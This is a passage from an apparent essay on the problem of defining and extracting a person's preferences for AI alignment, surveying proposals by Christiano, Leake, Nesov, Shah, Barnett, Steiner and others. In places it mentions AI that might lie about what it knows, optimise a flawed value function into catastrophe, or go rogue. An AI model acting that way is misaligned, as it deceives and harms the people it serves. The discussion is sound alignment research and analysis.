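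Yudkowsky didn't give a mathematical definition, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sketched one in 2012. He called his approach *indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process that would discover them. Christiano proposed using detailed recordings of a person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of how she makes decisions. The definition then places this model in a simple virtual world with an unlimited computer, where she can think for as long as she likes and simulate other people to help her. The machine's utility function is whatever she finally writes down. Christiano later said he didn't consider this an adequate solution.

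Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, which she formalised in 2023, does without the brain recordings. With Ana as the person, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A computer saves a very long random string as a question file and shows it to Ana. She has a day to write whatever she likes, and in the evening the computer saves her text as an answer file.
2. The AI's goal refers to all the programs that could compute a universe containing these two files, with more weight on simpler programs. The files mark the place and time, because such a long random string is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance.
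3. In each of these programs, replace the random string with a real question, such as "What should the AI's utility function be?". Run the program forward to the evening and read what the answer file now contains.
4. If Ana has written a utility function, that is the result. If she has written a further question, with notes on her progress, use this as the new string and return to step 3.
5. The AI tries to maximise the utility function that comes out at the end. It has to estimate the result by reasoning, since nobody could run all these programs.

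This partly answers the pointers problem, because the designers only have to identify two files, rather than define "Ana" or "wanting" in terms of physics. They could still pick the wrong file. A program might contain a backup of the question file, and changing the backup wouldn't change what Ana sees on her screen.

The chain in step 4 lets Ana spend a thousand days on the question. Every link starts from the same morning, so she never gets older or more tired from one link to the next, but she remembers nothing of the earlier days and has only the notes. If each link had a one in a thousand chance of ruining the work, say through a misleading note, and nobody corrected mistakes, a chain of a thousand links would succeed only 37% of the time. She could reduce the risk by having several chains check each other.

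### Does this only pass the problem on?

When Nesov described his approach in 2010, Dai asked how such a machine would leave us better off. It seemed to him that the machine would just contain exact simulations of us, who would build another machine to work out their preferences, and so on. He compared this to passing the buck recursively.

Nesov answered that the machine looks for the best strategy according to the person's preference, rather than doing what she would do, and that it can be better at this than she is. Building a machine that was no better would still stop her preference from drifting, so the problem would stay the same while the machine worked on it, even if solving it took forever. The machine would also protect her preference against rivals with other goals. He saw no regress in the definition, since he hadn't proposed a way to extract the preference.

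That explains why a machine with the right preference would be useful, but Dai's worry still applies to anyone who offers a method of extraction. Leake's chain defines a utility function only if some Ana eventually writes one down instead of leaving the question to the next. If one does, there is no infinite regress, but she has had to do the philosophy that the designers avoided. She has advantages over them, such as far more time and no competitor about to launch a machine first, but nobody has shown that more thinking by someone like Ana would solve the problem.

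A participant in another forum discussion found a different regress in Yudkowsky's proposal. There are probably many ways to make a "smarter version" of someone, and the resulting versions may want different things. Choosing which one to consult requires a system that can make ethical judgements, and anyone who already trusts a system to do that may have little need for the extrapolation.

The way the process starts may also affect its result. If Ana's choice between A and B depends on whether someone asks her to choose or to name a price, the wording of the first question in Leake's chain could also affect where the chain ends. The order in which she considers the arguments could matter too. If she spends the first hundred days reading about ambition, concludes that A is better and commits herself to that in her notes, she may read the case for leisure less sympathetically than if she had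 started with it.

The designer could run the process with many different starting questions and reading orders. If the results agree, that is some evidence of a stable preference, though all the runs might share a bias. If they disagree, the designer faces the structure problem again. One option is to keep only the comparisons that all the runs support, which is close to Yudkowsky's requirement of coherence but may leave A and B unranked. Another is to average the resulting utility functions, which requires putting them on a common scale.

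After a long reflection, Ana may also be too different from the Ana we meant to help. Each day's Ana might regard the next day's conclusions as a reasonable development of her own, even though the first Ana would be appalled by the last, just as the drinker can't taste one more grain of sugar but dislikes the thousandth cup. Leake's method keeps Ana closer to her present self than Christiano's does, because she starts afresh every morning. But this also limits what she can learn, because notes can't replace years of experience, which she might need to understand the value of raising a child.

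Nesov wanted the machine to stop preferences from drifting, but Carroll and colleagues warn against much the same thing, which they call lock-in. A process that starts from Ana on one particular morning gives that Ana authority over her later selves. She could use that authority to write a utility function that defers to her later wishes unless someone has manipulated her into them. She would then have to define manipulation clearly enough for a machine to apply the definition to changes she hasn't imagined.

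## Must both problems be solved, and can they be solved apart?

In Leake's chain, Ana has to solve both problems herself, because she decides both the form and the content of her answer. Designers who don't want to leave this to her must solve the problems themselves or have a machine do it. Some researchers think much of this work is unnecessary, and others doubt that the two problems are separate.

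### Starting with structure

Nesov worked on the structure problem first. In 2010 he gave three reasons for treating preference as an order on strategies. First, he thought it dealt with the ontology problem, which he called a "complete show-stopper". Second, it narrowed the search for the right kind of object to something from which one can compute a strategy, and a better strategy with more computation. Third, it turned extraction into the technical question of which order on strategies is an agent's preference, given the agent's program. He wasn't confident that this approach would lead anywhere, but it was the best one he knew of.

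Dai found the last reason unconvincing because he had even less idea how to derive an ordering of strategies from an arbitrary program than how to translate preferences between ontologies. Nesov granted that the next step was unclear, and claimed only that his first step provided a sounder basis for further work.

Exact definitions can be useful even when they lead to a negative result. Armstrong and Mindermann had to define reward functions and planners before they could prove that behaviour and simplicity don't determine a person's preferences. Without those definitions, people might still hope that more data would help.

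But a designer who chooses the structure of preferences before studying anyone may get it wrong. The program that recorded Ana as indifferent between A and B used an exact account of preference that didn't fit her. So a designer can start with the structure but needs evidence about people to finish it.

In 2019 Gordon Worley, who was working on a theory of human preferences for AI alignment, gave another reason to start there. He thought that if a very capable AI claims to have worked out what Ana wants, we need a theory of preferences to tell whether its answer captures everything she cares about. A powerful AI will push our idea of a preference to its limits, and Worley compared our present understanding with the foundations of mathematics 120 years earlier. Mathematicians then had a theory of sets that worked for ordinary purposes but produced contradictions when they pushed it to its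 limits.

Worley also thought the theory was within reach, because economists took only a few decades to develop an account of how people really choose once markets made such an account valuable, and nobody had yet needed a more precise one. That seems optimistic, since researchers found the preference reversals during those decades and still disagree about whether a stable preference lies beneath them.

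### What could designers leave to the machine?

Worley was arguing with Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning a person's errors along with her rewards. Shah distinguished a *theory* of human preferences from a *grounded definition* of them, which also requires running a computation whose output represents what people actually prefer. He doubted that anyone needs a grounded definition before building advanced AI. He argued that a superintelligent machine could work out our preferences by itself, so we only have to make sure it has a reason to learn and satisfy them.

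Worley called this passing the buck, since it assumes that the machine stays on our side while it does the work. Shah was less sure whether we need the theory, but could imagine doing without it. If we understood optimisation and agents well enough, we might be able to direct all of a machine's effort at trying to help a particular human. Worley objected that the difficulty is still there, hidden in what the human wants. Shah thought the hidden difficulties were in the words "optimisation", "try" and "help". He added that even if a good future requires us to work out our preferences, it doesn't follow that we have to do so before we build the machine.

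Worley and Shah didn't resolve whether a theory of preferences is necessary. Worley admitted that he had no decisive argument that it is, but he would rather have the theory and not need it than need it and not have it. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this wasn't a reason to work on preferences rather than some other neglected topic, such as how to detect that a system is optimising for something.

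An *assistance game* is a formal version of Shah's suggestion. The assistant and the user pursue the same goal, but only the user knows what it is. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana prefers A and a 40% chance that she prefers B, and that the right job is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If it picks A immediately, she gets 6 on average. If it asks first and then picks the job she names, she gets 10 minus 1 for the bother of being asked, which leaves 9. The assistant therefore asks her without being told to.

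However, the designers have already listed the goals Ana might have and given the assistant a rule that connects what she says with what she wants. One forum participant sympathetic to assistance games noted that the games' attractive properties hold when both the list and the rule are exactly right. If Ana doesn't rank A and B, neither candidate on the list is true, and the assistant will treat a more or less random answer as information. If her father is listening when the assistant asks, it may become confident that she wants A.

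The list of goals answers the structure problem, and the rule is the normative assumption that extraction needs. An assistance game therefore lets designers leave the machine to infer a person's preferences, but they still have to choose what form those preferences take and what counts as evidence of them. Researchers who studied assistance games alongside the problem of making machines safe to switch off reached a similar conclusion. They argue that such agents must be able to handle incomplete preferences and preferences that violate the continuity axiom.

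Assistance games are also hard to scale, because the assistant has to solve very hard decision problems and needs an accurate model of how its user behaves. Researchers had therefore explored these games only in simple settings before *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2025), which presents what it describes as the first scalable approach.

Armstrong's answer to anyone who wants to postpone the work is that if AI determines most of humanity's future, that future will contain some solution to all these problems, even if nobody ever wrote it down. People can supply the solution themselves, by using AI only as a tool and judging each result, as long as they understand the situations they face. As machines become more powerful, people will face situations that nobody has been in before, where their judgement is worse and manipulation is harder to notice. Armstrong worried that people might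 not notice this change, and thought that stating the problems clearly now would help them recognise when their judgement was no longer enough.

One reader of his agenda suggested that if a language model can imitate a person's inner monologue, we could take a shortcut by simulating a team of researchers and letting them solve AI safety without time pressure. The simulated researchers' preferences wouldn't have to be any more stable than ours. That may be true, but we would still have to decide whether to accept their solution, which is the difficulty Worley raised.

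### Do language models already have the answer?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the language model GPT-4 should make people more optimistic. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had long warned that human values are hard to specify. His argument depends on distinguishing three things a machine might do: know what people value, provide a definition of those values (a function anyone can consult to find the value of an outcome), and act on that definition.

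Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a capable AI to know what people value. But the AI's knowledge doesn't give us a definition of those values, because the AI might lie about what it knows or say nothing. Barnett argued that MIRI had also expected defining those values to be hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the story of Mickey Mouse, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and gets a flooded room because his instructions left out other things he cared about.

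GPT-4 generally did what people meant and answered ethical questions reasonably, in words anybody could check. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function, with about the reliability of an ordinary person's judgment. He didn't claim that the model cared about the outcomes. He also thought the complexity of human values shows only that machines have to learn them, whereas Nesov had taken it to show that nobody could write them all down.

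Some of the disagreement was about what "human values" means. A commenter pointed out that Barnett meant what you get by asking people, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would want after the long reflection Yudkowsky described. Such reflection requires new ideas and concepts, and the commenter thought it was as hard as making scientific discoveries independently, and far beyond GPT-4. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky himself had advised building machines for limited tasks first. A machine needs much less than a complete account of what is good in order to cure cancer without killing the patients.

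Another objection was that a definition has to be more exact the harder a machine optimises for it. Suppose a function scores 999 of 1,000 outcomes correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, a catastrophe. If Ana uses it to choose among ten outcomes picked at random, the catastrophe will be among them only 1% of the time. A machine that can bring about any of the 1,000 will choose the catastrophe every time. An ordinary person's judgement may therefore be good enough for choosing among a few outcomes but disastrous when a powerful machine optimises for it.

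Others accepted Barnett's point but thought it covered only a small part of the problem. Soares had long said that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal. One participant agreed that researchers had changed their minds since 2007, when extracting even approximate values safely had seemed impossible, but estimated that the change dealt with about half of one of the 43 reasons Yudkowsky listed for expecting disaster.

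For Ana, Barnett's function has two further limitations. It evaluates descriptions of outcomes, so it misses anything important that a description leaves out, as in Wentworth's example of the pictures that didn't show a genocide. It also reflects what people in general think. Nearly everyone agrees that it is better to be rescued from a fire unhurt than badly burned, but people reasonably differ over whether high pay is worth having no free time. Language models given hundreds of Ana's earlier answers would probably still barely distinguish her from other people on a new question. So the models have made it much easier to find out what most people want, but have helped far less with any one person.

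By 2026 some researchers had also become much more optimistic about how AI would act. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and thinks that models trained on human text now understand human values fairly innately. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. But Jan Leike of Anthropic said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because the models weren't yet really superhuman. In the same report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected many current methods to break down when models far surpass people.

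It may also be possible to make machines safe without giving them our goals. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on whether a machine rejects opportunities to go rogue. A machine could reject them on principle, as an honest accountant doesn't consider embezzlement, without caring about the same long-term outcomes as we do. If this works, neither problem has to be solved to prevent a catastrophe. But a machine that is safe only in this sense still can't tell whether to accept job A or job B for Ana.

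### Is there anything to check the answer against?

Charlie Steiner questioned whether "extraction" is the right word. In a comment on Armstrong's agenda, he argued that a person's utility function exists only in the AI's model of that person. On his view, people are clusters of atoms, atoms have no preferences, and preferences exist only as part of a simplified description of a person. So once designers have chosen a model of Ana and a procedure for learning her values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Steiner found this liberating, because it means the task is to make the best effort to model people as they want to be modelled, rather than to discover what they really prefer.

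Armstrong said this was one reason he wrote of *synthesising* or *constructing* a utility function rather than learning it. When Steiner worried about having to tell the public that people don't have preferences, Armstrong suggested the milder statement that people don't have *consistent* preferences, so the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. On Armstrong's account, Ana's partial preferences are still already in her head, and a synthesis that ignored them would be wrong, but her head contains no complete utility function for the finished one to match.

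Steiner's point about atoms doesn't establish his conclusion either. A single molecule has no temperature, and a gas has one only on a description that ignores where each molecule is. Yet a thermometer can be wrong, and we find out by comparing it with others. Ana's case likewise depends on whether different reasonable models of her agree. In nearly all of them, she will prefer B to C. They may well differ on A and B, and there Steiner could be right that nothing remains to be discovered.

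His proposal to model people as they want to be modelled has its own difficulty, because a machine needs a model of Ana to find out how she wants to be modelled. Suppose Ana says that machines should go by what people say, but she always picks apps that go by what people do. A machine that starts by trusting her words will infer that she wants it to trust her words, while one that starts by trusting her choices will infer that she wants it to trust her choices.

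If Steiner is even partly right, the two problems can't be fully separated, because some of what the machine extracts will come from how its designers chose to represent and combine her preferences. The reader who asked Armstrong about the function's domain reached a similar conclusion. Armstrong had put such questions in a separate part of his agenda, but this reader didn't think they could wait. Some kinds of AI can improve their model of the world as they go, but a utility function fixed at the start needs a domain at the start. The reader suggested beginning with naive models of the world and replacing them later.

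Armstrong gave a practical reason for working on the parts together. An account of what the symbols in a person's head refer to is easier to judge if you know what you will use it for, and someone who works on that question alone can't tell when to stop. His agenda only needs an account good enough to define partial preferences.

Much of the work on the two problems has been done separately and successfully. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem without needing to know what anyone preferred, and neuroscientists can record how a monkey's brain responds to juice without settling whether preferences are complete. But the two problems depend on each other when someone tries to use the results. To go from Ana's answers to a decision about her job, a designer has to assume both what form her preferences take and how her answers reflect them. If the decision is wrong, it may be hard to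 tell which assumption was at fault.

### Are preferences the wrong thing to extract?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues challenge all four theses of the "preferentist" approach, not only the two about modelling and serving a single person. The third is that maximising expected utility is what makes an agent rational, so designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard. The fourth is that aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. The authors intend the paper as a broad review with brief arguments, and don't claim that any of these arguments is decisive.

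Their main objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of the preferences alone leaves out something important. Suppose Ana chooses B over A because she thinks B is honest work. "Honest" is what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, unlike "good" or "bad". If a machine records only that she ranked B above A, it can't work out what to do when the firm offering B turns out to cheat its customers. If it also records her reason, it can predict that she will change her mind.

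They also object to the usual mathematical forms. A standard reward function depends only on the present state and action. If Ana wants to phone her grandmother once a week, the value of a call today depends on whether she has already phoned this week, so such a function can't express her wish unless the state includes a record of past calls. They suggest using languages for describing sequences of events, and representing conflicting values by several numbers or by an incomplete ranking. Designers could build tools that are coherent only within their own task, instead of machines whose preferences are coherent everywhere.

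Most of these suggestions change the answer to the structure problem without abandoning preferences. A utility function can take honesty as an input, and the paper proposes that machines learn such concepts as inputs to decisions. But its final proposal changes the aim, which is now that each machine should follow norms that suit its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. A machine that advises Ana about jobs would behave like a good careers adviser. It would explain the contract honestly and wouldn't exploit her tiredness, whether or not she would have ranked those things highly. Other machines would follow other norms, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences.

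In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes similar, more recent work by Joe Edelman and colleagues, who in 2025 applied the distinction between thick and thin to whole models of value. In a thin model, a value counts as it stands, even if it comes from manipulation, addiction or an imbalance of power. In a thick model, each value has a limited definition and a justification that someone can examine. For example, a thin model might record only that Ana keeps opening a gambling app, while a thick one would need a reason to count this among her values. Li also gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may focus on the patient as a whole and doctors on accurate diagnosis. If developers pool both groups' preferences, the machine may lose each profession's standards.

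One traditional defence of preferences is that people are better off when they get what they want. Li notes the standard objections that people may be misinformed or may have adapted their wishes to bad circumstances. Ana might want little free time because she has never had any. A defender can answer that a machine should serve her *ideal* preferences, the ones she would have if she were rational and well informed. This keeps preferences as the aim but makes extraction harder, because nobody can observe ideal preferences.

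Roles provide a better-defined target, but they don't determine which job Ana should take. A good careers adviser asks what the client wants, so a machine in that role still has to solve the extraction problem. The problem is smaller, because the adviser needs to know only what Ana wants from a job and can leave the choice to her when the answer is unclear. The proposal therefore helps more when the machine advises Ana than when it has to decide for her.

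Someone also has to choose the norms. People can sometimes agree on a rule for different reasons, even if they would never agree on a ranking of outcomes. But when they disagree about the rule, they again face much the same problem of combining rankings. Li adds that public deliberation works only as well as the institutions that support it, so communities without the means to organise may have less influence over the result. In one study, members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own.

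### Where the effort goes

Arb Research estimated in its 2025 review of technical AI safety that more than 500 full-time researchers were "in some sense" working on *iterative alignment*, which adjusts trained models by optimising their outputs. Most of them work on teams at AI companies that use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reviewers list assumptions behind this work, including that the models learn a roughly human ontology and that noise in the data doesn't hide people's preferences. The work therefore tries to extract preferences while assuming a good deal about their structure, and it mostly aims at what users in general want.

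The alternatives are much smaller. The same review's online entry *Aligning to context* covers attempts to align AI with human practices and institutions instead of a separate utility function. It lists an estimated five full-time researchers and includes *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* among the results. These researchers think that many classic alignment problems come from a "type error about human values", which is similar to Wentworth's complaint that nobody knows the type signature of wanting things.

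The review has separate entries for agent foundations, Wentworth and Lorell's work on a theory of concepts, and an agenda led by Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and machines, defines alignment between two agents, and translates between their ontologies. Such a theory would address both problems at once. The entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, whose title suggests that some researchers hope to avoid extracting preferences.

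According to *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 24 research agendas address the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and six address the difficulty of keeping a machine open to correction. These counts are rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Their categories also don't match the two problems. The 24 include work on better feedback data and on the personalities of chatbots, and few involve trying to say what a preference is.

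In 2026 a forum contributor mapped research agendas against a list of open problems, using a single column, "value learning", for both the form of a person's values and the evidence for what they are. The contributor found little work on Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition or on whose values count when minds can be copied or changed, but warned that some of the map's gaps might be errors or might result from researchers using different terms for the same thing. The contributor revised the map in August after readers' comments.
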